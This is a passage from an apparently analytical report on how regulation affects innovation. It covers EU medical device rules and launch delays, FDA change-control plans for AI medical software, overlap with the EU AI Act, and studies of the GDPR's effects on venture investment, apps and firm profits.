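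The review takes only about half of this time. MedTech Europe's *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), a set of slides for the EU's coordination group on devices, divides the wait for a quality-system certificate into 28% before the review, 49% for the review and 23% to issue the certificate. A firm might therefore wait more than four months after the review for the certificate it needs before it can sell.

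Notified bodies and device makers blame each other. Team-NB reports that 65% of the device files its members receive lack at least half of the required information. Half of the device makers in MedTech Europe's survey had suffered a serious delay or a refusal because a notified body challenged their clinical evidence. They cited unclear expectations about that evidence more than any other obstacle. Both complaints can be true, since a firm that doesn't know what to send will often send an incomplete file. The Commission found that firms and notified bodies each accounted for about half of the time taken.

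A coordination group of national authorities published more than 100 guidance documents on the two laws, but only about 40% of respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought the documents made the law clearer. Experience helped more, as 77% of MedTech Europe's respondents found the next product file faster to certify once a company had one certified. This resembles what Stern found about finished reviews in the United States. European firms saw no such improvement for quality-system certificates.

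The costs were also hard to predict. Device makers paid notified bodies an average of about €137,000 for a quality-system certificate and €176,000 for the assessment of a technical file, and MedTech Europe says these fees had nearly doubled. Firms valued their own staff's work at about €3.9 million, more than ten times the two fees combined. A careful firm would have done some of that work under any law, and the estimates vary widely between companies. Even so, the gap is so large that cutting fees alone would not help much.

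### Where companies say they launch first

MedTech Europe asked 64 large device makers and 74 small and medium-sized ones where they preferred to seek approval first, before and after the MDR began:

| First choice for approval | Large, before | Large, after | Small and medium-sized, before | Small and medium-sized, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| US | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
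| UK | 2% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Elsewhere | 12% | 14% | 9% | 15% |

The share of firms that put the EU first fell by 33 percentage points among large makers and 19 points among smaller ones. People often quote these figures as percentage falls, but the relative falls were 46% and 25%. In this sample, the drop amounts to about 21 large companies and 14 smaller ones.

The respondents were few but held an estimated 35–40% of the European market, so their answers matter commercially. But they were recalling in 2024 what they had preferred before May 2021, and MedTech Europe is a trade association that was campaigning for easier rules. Among the device makers, 93% had already moved at least some products to the new system, so the sample probably leaves out companies that gave up on Europe, which may be among the firms the MDR affected most.

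In the BCG survey, 89% of executives planned to prioritise FDA authorisation. Among companies that already held European certificates, 23% now ranked the EU behind Japan and China. BCG advises device companies, and the executives had an incentive to tell European lawmakers that they might go elsewhere. A company that prioritises the FDA could also still launch in Europe a month later.

In the summer of 2025, four German industry organisations surveyed 245 manufacturers, 209 of them headquartered in Germany, for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, 2025). About 40% said they no longer launched innovations in the EU because of the two laws. More than half of these launched them elsewhere, most often in the United States. The rest apparently didn't launch them at all, which would be the greater loss, because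 no patients would get the products. The organisations state that they ran the survey to gather evidence for a revision of the law. Their questions also named the two laws as the cause, which makes it easy for a firm to blame them for a decision that had several causes.

The consultancy EY did a study for the Commission in 2023 and 2024, with 470 survey respondents. Germany accounted for 19% of the answers, Italy for 10%, and France and the Netherlands for 9% each. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) reports that 57% had reduced their range of devices. It gives both 17% and 24% as the share that had stopped production, without explaining the difference. Among large firms, 69% had cut their range, compared with 13% of small ones, perhaps because large firms have more marginal products to drop. None of these figures shows where companies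 launch new products.

Besides manufacturers, EY's respondents included consultants and notified bodies, which earn fees from complicated rules. According to the Commission's evaluation, 71% of consultants and notified bodies thought the new laws had increased trust in the system, compared with 46% of firms and trade associations. Answers evidently depend on how respondents earn their living, and the trade surveys include only the less satisfied group.

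The surveys all point in the same direction, and the change among large firms is too big for faulty memories to explain easily. But the surveys record preferences, plans and explanations, and none compares the dates when the same device was approved in both places, as Jugo did for the earlier period. Eudamed is now collecting certificates and device registrations, so somebody could make that comparison for recent devices.

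### Research, factories and headquarters

In the German-speaking survey, almost 70% of companies had kept their research and development (R&D) in the EU over the past five years. Nearly 15% had moved part of it out and almost 4% had moved all of it out. About 2% had moved some or all of it back. Companies therefore moved research out of the EU much less often than they moved first launches.

In the same survey, 53% of companies had cut the number of their R&D projects because of the two laws, and almost half of these reported a cut of more than 75%. MedTech Europe's figures are more mixed. Projects to develop new devices decreased at 48% of large device makers and increased at 19%. Among smaller ones, they decreased at 54% and increased at 13%. But R&D budgets rose at 39% of large firms and fell at 18%, and they rose at 41% of smaller firms and fell at 33%. MedTech Europe suspects that companies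 spent the extra money on recertifying old products. If so, the MDR raised R&D spending while reducing new development.

The Commission reports that patents granted in the sector rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, and applications by 19%. But among the German-speaking manufacturers, 22% said they were applying for fewer patents and 4% for more. Some patents granted by 2024 came from research begun before the MDR applied, so a decline could still appear. The increase is also consistent with companies continuing to invent in Europe but selling the results elsewhere first.

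The evidence that the MDR leads firms to move factories out of the EU is weaker. Of the manufacturers with production in the EU, 62% planned to stay and 34% planned to move some or all of it out. Those planning to move blamed energy prices, wages, a shortage of skilled workers and general bureaucracy, including restrictions on PFAS chemicals. The MDR gives a firm little direct reason to move a factory, because a device made in Mexico needs the same European certificate as one made in Bavaria. A maker might still shift production towards the market where it sells first, but the survey can't show how often this happens. Neither this survey nor MedTech Europe's gives figures on headquarters.

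### Other reasons to start in America

The United States is the largest device market in the world, and Europe, at about €170 billion, is the second largest. Market size can't by itself explain why firms now launch in the US first, because the American market was also larger in the 2000s, when they launched in Europe first. But it helps explain why they chose the US once Europe no longer offered an earlier launch. If the European certificate now takes about 20 months and requires more clinical data, a young company can no longer count on early European sales to help pay for its American trial, so it might as well begin with the bigger market.

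Prices may also have encouraged firms to launch in the US first. BCG's report lists pressure on reimbursement, the amount that health systems pay for a device, among the reasons for Europe's decline, and it mentions Brexit, which split the British market from the EU's. Investors' influence is harder to judge because these surveys didn't measure it. A start-up with American investors might go to the FDA first whatever European law required. The FDA's reforms also made the US route more attractive while Europe's rules were getting harder to meet.

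The European certificate may also be losing value outside Europe. MedTech Europe says the certificate gives full or partial access to more than 100 other jurisdictions. But Switzerland, Brazil, Britain and Australia have been reviewing whether to admit devices based on decisions by other regulators, such as the FDA. If they do, an FDA decision will give access to more markets than it used to.

One way to separate these causes is to compare firms whose European rules became much stricter with firms whose rules hardly changed, such as makers of simple class I products that still declare their own compliance. If both groups now prefer the United States, the MDR is probably not the main reason. MedTech Europe surveyed makers of laboratory tests and found that the share of large ones that put the EU first fell from 85% to 45%. But the IVDR tightened the rules for these firms too, so they cannot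 be the comparison group.

### What a longer patent might do

Long reviews also shorten the time in which a patent protects a device on the market. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, including any time the device spends waiting for its certificate. The German-speaking manufacturers reported that often only about 12 years of patent-protected sales remain. For medicines, European law restores some of the lost time through a supplementary protection certificate. In a case brought by Boston Scientific, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these certificates don't cover devices, so only new legislation could extend them to devices. American law allows patent extensions for some devices.

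Suppose a device earns the same profit every year until its patent expires, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. At launch, twelve years of profit are worth 6.8 times the annual profit, and fifteen years are worth 7.6 times. The three extra years lengthen the patent's remaining life by a quarter but raise its value by only about 12%, because the profit from those years comes last and is discounted most.

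In 2026 Andreas Peters, a patent attorney who lectures on patent and device law in Rosenheim, Germany, published a fuller model of this incentive. The firm in the model continuously chooses how much effort to put into development, weighing the cost of more effort now against the higher value of the project. It can sell in the EU and the United States, and some of the work, such as clinical trials and quality systems, is useful for both. Peters then models a three-year extension for class III devices in Europe.

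If the EU is the only market, effort directed at the EU rises by 13.46%. If the firm sells in both the EU and America, its total effort rises by 5.6%, or 0.42 times as much. Peters attributes the smaller figure to firms that plan for the whole world and already have an extension in America. But the first percentage measures only effort directed at the EU, while the second measures total effort. If 42% of a firm's effort went into Europe, a 13.46% rise in that part, with no change in the American part, would raise the total by about 5.6%. So the smaller figure doesn't necessarily show that the policy works less well when firms have a choice of markets.

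The model estimates the effect of a proposed remedy. It doesn't measure how much development the MDR prevented or how many launches moved, so Azamatov and colleagues are too generous when they write that it has moved the harm done by regulatory delay "from assertion to estimation". Peters gives narrow ranges around both results (12.8–14.1% and 4.3–7.1%), but these don't account for real firms behaving differently from the one in the model. American device makers seldom use the extension they already have, which is a reason to expect a smaller response. The policy would also leave patients without competing versions for three more years, which Peters takes into account when looking for the best length of extension.

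### Strictness or unpredictability

Large firms now launch first in the United States, even though its strictest test, premarket approval, is at least as demanding as Europe's. This suggests that strictness alone did not drive them away from Europe. Executives also rated the FDA far more predictable than Europe's system. When MedTech Europe asked 96 device makers what would help most with the move to the MDR, 28 mentioned clear and consistent requirements from notified bodies, 27 mentioned predictable timelines, and only 18 mentioned more capacity at notified bodies. Firms may find it more tactful to ask for clarity than for less safety testing, but their answers are consistent with their choice to launch first in the United States.

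This argument is weaker for moderate-risk devices, which are far more numerous and seldom need a clinical trial in the United States. Many respondents to the Commission's consultations thought Europe's evidence requirements were disproportionate for low- and medium-risk devices. Europe may now be stricter than the United States for these products, so a firm that launches in the US first could be avoiding strictness, uncertainty or both. Neither MedTech Europe nor the German associations break down launch choices by risk class.

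Strictness probably did more damage to old and specialised products. A maker can know what a new certificate will cost and still decide that a device for a few hundred patients a year isn't worth it. Of 22 companies in the German-speaking survey that had sold orphan devices, which treat rare conditions, 14 had already dropped some because of the two laws. In MedTech Europe's survey, 29% of makers of such devices planned to move none of them to the MDR. BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) lists disappearing devices and the lack of special routes among the concerns of doctors, who have no products to sell, though it agrees that the old directives needed reform.

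On this evidence, unpredictability probably did more to move the first launches of new devices to America, while the cost of strict rules probably did more to remove old and niche devices from Europe. The first conclusion is less certain because the EU raised the evidence requirements, started with too few notified bodies and left the standards unclear, all at the same time and for the same firms. Long waits also cost firms money however predictable they are, so the delay would have done some harm even if every firm had known that its certificate would take exactly 20 months. No survey asked firms to price the length of the wait separately from their uncertainty about it.

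### The repairs

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets a maximum time for each step of a notified body's work. It applies from 25 February 2027, except to assessments under agreements signed before that date.

| Step | Maximum time | Times the body may stop the clock for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Check the application and sign a contract | 30 days | 1 |
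| Audit the quality system | 120 days | 4 |
| Examine the product's technical file | 90 days | 4 |
| Decide and issue the certificate | 20 days | 1 |

Under the usual procedure for high-risk devices, the body has to run the audit and the product examination in parallel, so the limits add up to 170 days, less than six months. Firms reported 19 to 22 months. But the clock starts only when the application is complete, and it stops while the maker answers questions. The body can stop it twice more for each additional site it has to inspect. It also stops while an expert panel or another regulator gives an opinion. The body and the maker agree on how long each stop lasts, and the regulation sets no maximum.

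The limits therefore apply mainly to the half of the delay that notified bodies cause. If a body misses its deadline, the maker doesn't get an automatic certificate, and the body has to continue until it decides. Firms will also gain some certainty about cost, because bodies must give an estimate in advance, including typical charges for later inspections, and warn the maker of any increase above 10%. Bodies may no longer repeat the original assessment when a certificate comes up for renewal. In *MedTech Europe's New EU rules (2026)*, the industry welcomed the regulation as an important short-term measure but still wanted the law itself revised.

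The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 would do that. *Medical Device & In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Device Regulations*, a presentation by Alkhayat, a Commission official, lists its aims as simpler procedures, more proportionate requirements and better predictability. The proposal would set legal criteria for breakthrough and orphan devices, give those devices priority and let their makers submit evidence in stages. It would also let companies agree in advance on some later changes to software, involve experts from the Commission and other countries in supervising notified bodies, and give the European Medicines Agency a larger supporting role. The Commission has meanwhile started a pilot that, much like the American programme, offers makers of breakthrough devices early advice and priority without relaxing any legal requirement.

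Azamatov and colleagues point out that the proposal would not add capacity at notified bodies or compensate for lost patent time. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and until they do, firms have a reason to delay their applications.

The regulation on assessment times limits the wait without changing the required evidence, so if nothing else changed, a return of first launches to Europe after 2027 would suggest that unpredictability had been driving firms away. But if the proposal becomes law at about the same time, lighter requirements will arrive together with clearer deadlines, as they did when the FDA moved devices to lower classes, and the effects of clarity and strictness will be hard to separate. Better data will come either way, because notified bodies will have to publish their median assessment times and costs every year. The first reports are due by 30 April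 2028, four months after the last old certificates for high-risk devices expire.

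## 2016 to 2026: AI software under medical device law

Medical device law covers both hip implants and software that looks for tumours on scans, which makes medical software the closest existing case of AI that has to pass a demanding safety review before sale. A hip implant stays much the same for as long as its maker sells it. The software can improve each time its maker retrains it on new data, and it may get worse without retraining because hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change.

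In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 partly settled which software counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis for the advice. Software that analyses scans remained a device.

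### Why an update could need a new clearance

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A firm with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval (PMA), where the firm generally has to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily cross either threshold because it is meant to change how well the device works.

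*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which also covers devices for adults, reports median review times for AI devices of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 days for a De Novo request, and 349 days for a PMA, the last based on only four approvals. At the median 510(k) time, a firm that waited for each clearance before filing the next update could release fewer than three updates a year, even if it needed no time to prepare them.

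European device makers have the same problem. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, report that the cost and paperwork of updates often lead firms to sell a model that never changes. Such a model gradually loses accuracy as patients and clinical practice change, so a review meant to keep a device safe can make it less safe.

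### What a firm files and what it may then change

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a different approach, in which a firm describes the changes it expects to make and the agency reviews them together with the device. The FDA calls the firm's description a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The third covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the firm will limit the risks.

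Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the firm can make any change in it without filing again, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan can even cover software that updates itself automatically. The guidance uses invented products to show where the limits lie:

| Product | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still catching about as many real cases | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
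| Software that analyses photos of skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a thermal camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The last example shows that a plan commits the firm to a method as well as a result. Even a better model needs a new submission if the firm could not test it in the way it had promised.

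The statutory standard for selling a device stayed the same, so the plans mainly made the rules clearer. They also reduced some delay, since a firm no longer waits for permission before each planned change. When a later applicant claims equivalence to a device with a plan, the FDA compares the new product with the version it originally reviewed, so the original firm's later improvements don't raise the standard for other applicants.

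The move from discussion paper to final guidance took more than five and a half years. The FDA published an action plan in January 2021, and Congress gave the change plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA then issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the reissued version includes a flowchart for making the decision.

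Some firms didn't wait for the final guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. The guidance came out only that December, so their makers must have filed nearly all of these plans under the draft. Some makers of the other 140 devices may have been waiting for the final guidance, but a plan also adds work to the first application and is useful only to a firm that knows what it will want to change.

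### One update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Doctors find this disease hard to distinguish from more than 200 related ones. When a scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change plan.

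The first version used only the scan. For the second, IMVARIA added a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old version for patients whose records lack this information. The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original and to show that its accuracy was no more than ten percentage points worse.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The software correctly identified 44.6% of fibrosis patients, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and these figures imply that the new one was right about eight of them. The improvement could be due to chance,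 but the plan required only evidence that the software had not become much worse.

The plan probably saved IMVARIA months on one update, and the saving would grow with every further update. Without a plan, the firm would have had to file a new submission, most likely a 510(k), and wait a little over four months if the review took the median time. It would have had to build and test the new version either way. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such improvements "could take years" to reach patients under the old system, and that the plan spares the firm a new clinical study for each revision. But review time alone doesn't add up to years, and the FDA might not have required a new study.

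The plan has a weakness, because IMVARIA tested the new model on patients from the original study. It trained the model on different people, but a firm that tests many updates on the same 300 patients may start to favour versions that happen to suit them. The FDA asks firms how they will compare each update with both the original version and later ones, which should at least stop small losses in performance from adding up unnoticed.

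### Who entered the American market, and how

The FDA's public list had 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, according to Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*:

| Specialty | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,212 | 9 | 9 | 1,230 |
| Cardiovascular | 144 | 6 | 4 | 154 |
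| Neurology | 69 | 4 | 0 | 73 |
| All others | 128 | 21 | 8 | 157 |
| Total | 1,553 | 40 | 21 | 1,614 |

The FDA authorised 18 AI medical devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Its list of these devices is incomplete, because the agency finds them mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. Some products also appear on the list more than once. The Israeli company Aidoc has 35 entries for six product names, mostly because it obtained a separate clearance for each condition its software can flag. Alshahrani estimates that the list's 1,614 entries represent 1,195 distinct devices.

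About half of the 559 manufacturers on the list first appeared in 2023 or later, and 87 received their first authorisation in 2025. A quarter of the entries are for scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, and seven large companies hold 72% of those entries. Smaller firms are more common among makers of standalone software.

Stern found that the first device of its kind waits longest for approval, which might lead companies to cluster around a few uses. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, applies this finding to medical software and cites Stern for the point that the time and cost of approval reduce the incentive to innovate. Among AI devices, the median De Novo review took about twice as long as the median 510(k) review. Part of that gap comes from the De Novo route's more demanding requirements, so novelty alone doesn't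 explain it.

Of the 19 De Novo grants for AI devices before 2023, 16 led to later 510(k) clearances in the same product category. The largest group followed a 2018 grant for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. The grant created a category with written requirements, and 27 manufacturers have since obtained 85 more clearances in it. A single completed review thus seems to have opened a market, much as Stern found for high-risk devices. But the first manufacturer and its followers may all have entered simply because hospitals wanted stroke software.

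### How much evidence the devices have

The FDA seldom requires a clinical trial for 510(k) clearance. Alshahrani cites research by Windecker and colleagues, who found clinical performance studies for only 505 of 903 AI devices. Wu and colleagues found that most evaluations used past records, often from a single hospital. Muehlematter and colleagues traced clearances back through the earlier devices they relied on and found that many led to products with no AI.

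Buyers can't always tell whether a device will work for their own patients. The public summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% of the devices authorised in 2024 and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%.

Firms had recalled only 43 of the 903 devices, but this is only limited evidence that the devices are safe. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports of problems with AI devices and found that many lacked basic details, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI was at fault. Most of the devices are also only a few years old. European cardiologists could learn from an American stent trial how well a product worked, but hospitals often cannot learn this from an AI device's clearance.

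### Two laws for one product in Europe

Under the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. If the device uses AI, that requirement also makes it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Its maker must then meet the Act's heavier requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, in addition to device law. Guidance from 2025 lets a notified body check both sets of requirements in one assessment, but the maker still has to satisfy both.

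The AI Act and the MDR also treat updates differently. The AI Act lets a firm define future changes in its first assessment and make them later without a new one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be, and that its concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in device law. An update could therefore count as planned under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under the MDR.

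In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end most of the overlap by moving device law from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of existing product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but not to those in Section B. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that left device law in Section A. AI-enabled devices therefore remain high-risk, but Azamatov and colleagues report that the amendment deferred the duties to 2 August 2028. The Commission may waive requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it must adopt the legal acts that do this by 2 August 2027.

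The pending device reform proposal would put medical software in class I by default and raise its class according to how serious the patient's situation is. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that a lower class could also take a device out of the AI Act's high-risk group, but it thinks the new criteria leave too much room for interpretation. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, think the wording would leave very little software in class I. The proposal, which is meant to loosen the rule, might therefore mostly make it less clear which software belongs in class I, and no outside body would check software wrongly placed there.

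The proposal would also add change plans to device law, to be agreed between the maker and its notified body. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but stress that plans work only for changes a firm can foresee. Software that keeps learning unpredictably from new data, or that uses changing tools and databases to carry out tasks, would still fit badly. Freyer and colleagues expect the reform to pass in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a firm that starts developing a product for Europe can't be sure of its risk class, how freely it may update the software or which AI Act duties will apply. Officials have promised answers within about two years, and the theory of waiting predicts that firms will hold back in that situation.

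There is little evidence on how European software firms have responded. Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, wrote to 691 manufacturers in 2025 and received 35 answers. Six of the 26 firms that had planned a launch had cancelled one because of the MDR, and ten of the 35 were at least considering closing down. Firms with grievances were probably more likely to reply, but grievances are a less likely explanation for the firms' views on certification. Between 21 and 24 firms thought a European certificate worthwhile for selling to doctors, institutions or insurers, but only 8 thought so for selling to consumers. Approval seems to help sales where buyers know what it means, as it did with stents. A firm that sells to consumers has more reason to call its product a wellness app and avoid the law.

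### Growth on the lighter route

The American record shows that fast growth and many new firms are possible when products need permission before sale, but not that the requirement caused either. Image recognition improved everywhere in those years, and no comparable group of medical software was exempt from the rules. The FDA's list also omits any firm that gave up before getting an authorisation.

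The record contains even less evidence about the strictest route, PMA. Only 21 of the 1,614 authorisations came through it, and four of those were supplements to earlier approvals, which leaves 17 original approvals in three decades. If the FDA had required a large trial from every AI maker, fewer would almost certainly have entered the market, but hospitals would have known more about what they were buying.

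By mid-2026, the products most like today's general-purpose AI had not reached the market. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. Such software can invent facts and behave differently from one setting to another, and some people have proposed regulating it more like a health professional than a device. In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to RecovryAI's generative AI program, which patients use directly. That status brings closer contact with reviewers, but the company still has to find out what evidence they will accept.

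## 2016 to 2026: Europe's data protection law and AI Act

For companies that sell chatbots, recommendation systems or software that sorts job applications, the main European law until recently was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle information about people. Opponents of new AI rules often cite it as proof that European regulation drives investment away, and economists have had several years to measure its effects.

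The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. A firm needs a legal ground, such as informed consent, to process personal data. It must let people see, correct and erase the data it holds about them, and it must report data breaches promptly. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based.

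Some of these strict demands are also vague. A firm may process some data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but in 2018 courts had rarely ruled on what that meant. Each member state has its own enforcement authority, and these authorities can differ over what counts as compliance. The GDPR was both strict and unclear, as the MDR was for medical devices, so its total effect doesn't show whether strictness or unclear rules caused the harm.

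### Venture funding after May 2018

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. Relative to the American start-ups, the European ones closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. That version covered July 2017 to September 2018, while the published version covers January 2014 to April 2019. The published version's main result, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), is a 26.1% fall in the number of monthly deals. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that depend more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old.

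If American investors kept money at home instead of sending it to Europe, the comparison counted those deals twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States. But the fall was about as large when Jia and colleagues compared Europe with countries other than the United States, where double counting is less of a problem. Another bias makes the law's effect look smaller, because many American start-ups have European users and so are also covered by the GDPR.

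The timing of the fall in funding suggests that unclear rules played a part. According to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the effects were much smaller before enforcement than after it, although deals for consumer-facing start-ups did fall early. If a known compliance cost had put investors off, funding should have fallen soon after the law passed, because investors had known its text since April 2016 and a start-up that raised money in 2017 would operate mostly under it.

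*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that small firms often rely on how large platforms interpret the law. Many of those platforms announced their approach to the GDPR only around May 2018, when enforcement began, and some revised it later. The theory of waiting predicts that investment will recover once a rule is clear, but enforcement only started the process in which regulators and courts would decide what the GDPR meant. The fall in investment was largest in the first six months, which is consistent with some of the doubt clearing after that.

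Investors who ignored the law until it made headlines would produce much the same pattern. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that Google searches for "GDPR" rose only slightly until the quarter when the law took effect, and then jumped.

Better evidence comes from comparing investors by location. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), deals fell by 22.2% for investors from outside the EU, 15.8% for those from other EU countries, and 12.1% for those from the start-up's own country. A start-up has the same legal duties whoever funds it, so compliance costs alone should deter near and distant investors about equally. Distant investors know less about how strictly the local authority will enforce the law, which may explain why they pulled back more.

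The 2025 study found a similar gap. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%, while the 12.98% fall for European investors could be due to chance. Americans also became more likely to invest as junior partners alongside a European lead investor, who could presumably judge the legal risk for them. However, American investors had good alternatives at home, so even a perfectly clear law might have driven them away first if they expected it to reduce their returns slightly. Uncertainty about how the law would be applied probably explains a good part of the fall in funding, but Jia and colleagues had no measure of clarity with which to test this.

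### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) reports that about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter in the year before enforcement of the data protection law began, and 600,000 a quarter just after. About a third of all available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

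The apps that disappeared together had only about 3.3% of the market, so most users lost little. Janßen and colleagues argue that the loss of apps that were never launched did more harm. In their model, a developer estimates what an app will earn and builds it if the estimate exceeds the cost. The law raised the cost and reduced the expected earnings, because developers now needed consent to process user data and so could earn less from targeted advertising. Developers therefore dropped ideas that had looked only barely profitable.

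Developers know what their existing apps earn, so the data protection law removed mostly apps that few people used. But developers often badly misjudge what a new app will earn, and some unpromising ideas become hits. The number of new apps that reached a large audience fell by about 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the law reduces the benefit users get from apps by 32%. This estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy, though apps did become less intrusive. Weighted by use, the share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from 57% to 47%, partly because of a trend that began before the law.

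The GDPR covers every app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected apps for comparison. Anything else that changed in the Play Store in mid-2018 could account for part of the fall. The law is still the most likely cause of much of it, because departures jumped suddenly when enforcement began, but the percentages are less reliable than those from a study with a control group.

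For apps, strictness seems to have mattered more than uncertainty about the law. The model assumes that developers know what the law will cost them, and this known cost is enough to produce every effect in the model. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48% named additional costs, and 36% said they didn't know enough about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Uncertainty still affected some developers, including one who withdrew several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey missed developers who had given up by 2019.

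### Profits and the kind of products firms develop

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) provides the most widely quoted estimate of the GDPR's effect on profits, covering firms in 61 countries and 34 industries. It measures a firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that its industry in its country sells to the EU, and compares more exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after 2018. In *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente report that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at companies that target European markets. Tech Monitor reports that, within information technology, profits fell by about 12% at small firms and 4.6% at large ones.

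The journal version, published two years later, has smaller numbers. Its replication files (Frey and Presidente, 2024) cover 31 countries and 22 industries. In this version, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2024) found a 2.1% fall in profits at technology firms and no fall in sales. The two estimates cover different groups of firms, so the second doesn't simply correct the first. The figure of 8% across 61 countries comes from the earlier draft.

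The 2024 paper attributes the lower profits to higher costs, including larger wage bills. This suggests that the law's strictness did the harm, but a company's accounts don't separate what it paid to protect data from what it paid lawyers to explain an unclear rule. Sales figures also show no sign that the law attracted customers. Strict testing led more patients to get stents because doctors could read the results, but few customers can see how well a company protects their data.

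Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer used a survey of German firms and found that the GDPR shifted product innovation from radical products, which are new to the market, to incremental ones, which improve on what exists. Higher costs could cause this shift if radical products need more personal data. An unclear law could also cause it, because lawyers have already reviewed products similar to an incremental one, much as the first medical device of its kind waits longer for approval than later ones. Survey answers about finished products can't show which explanation is right.

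Investment in data centres sometimes rose after countries restricted transfers of personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied data centre openings in 158 countries. They found no response to such national laws in most countries, but in some economies openings rose by a third after the introduction of rules as strict as the GDPR. Openings of cryptocurrency data centres, which these laws don't affect, did not change. Firms that can't easily send data abroad have to process it locally, so this is evidence that a strict rule can move investment. It doesn't show that firms like clear rules.

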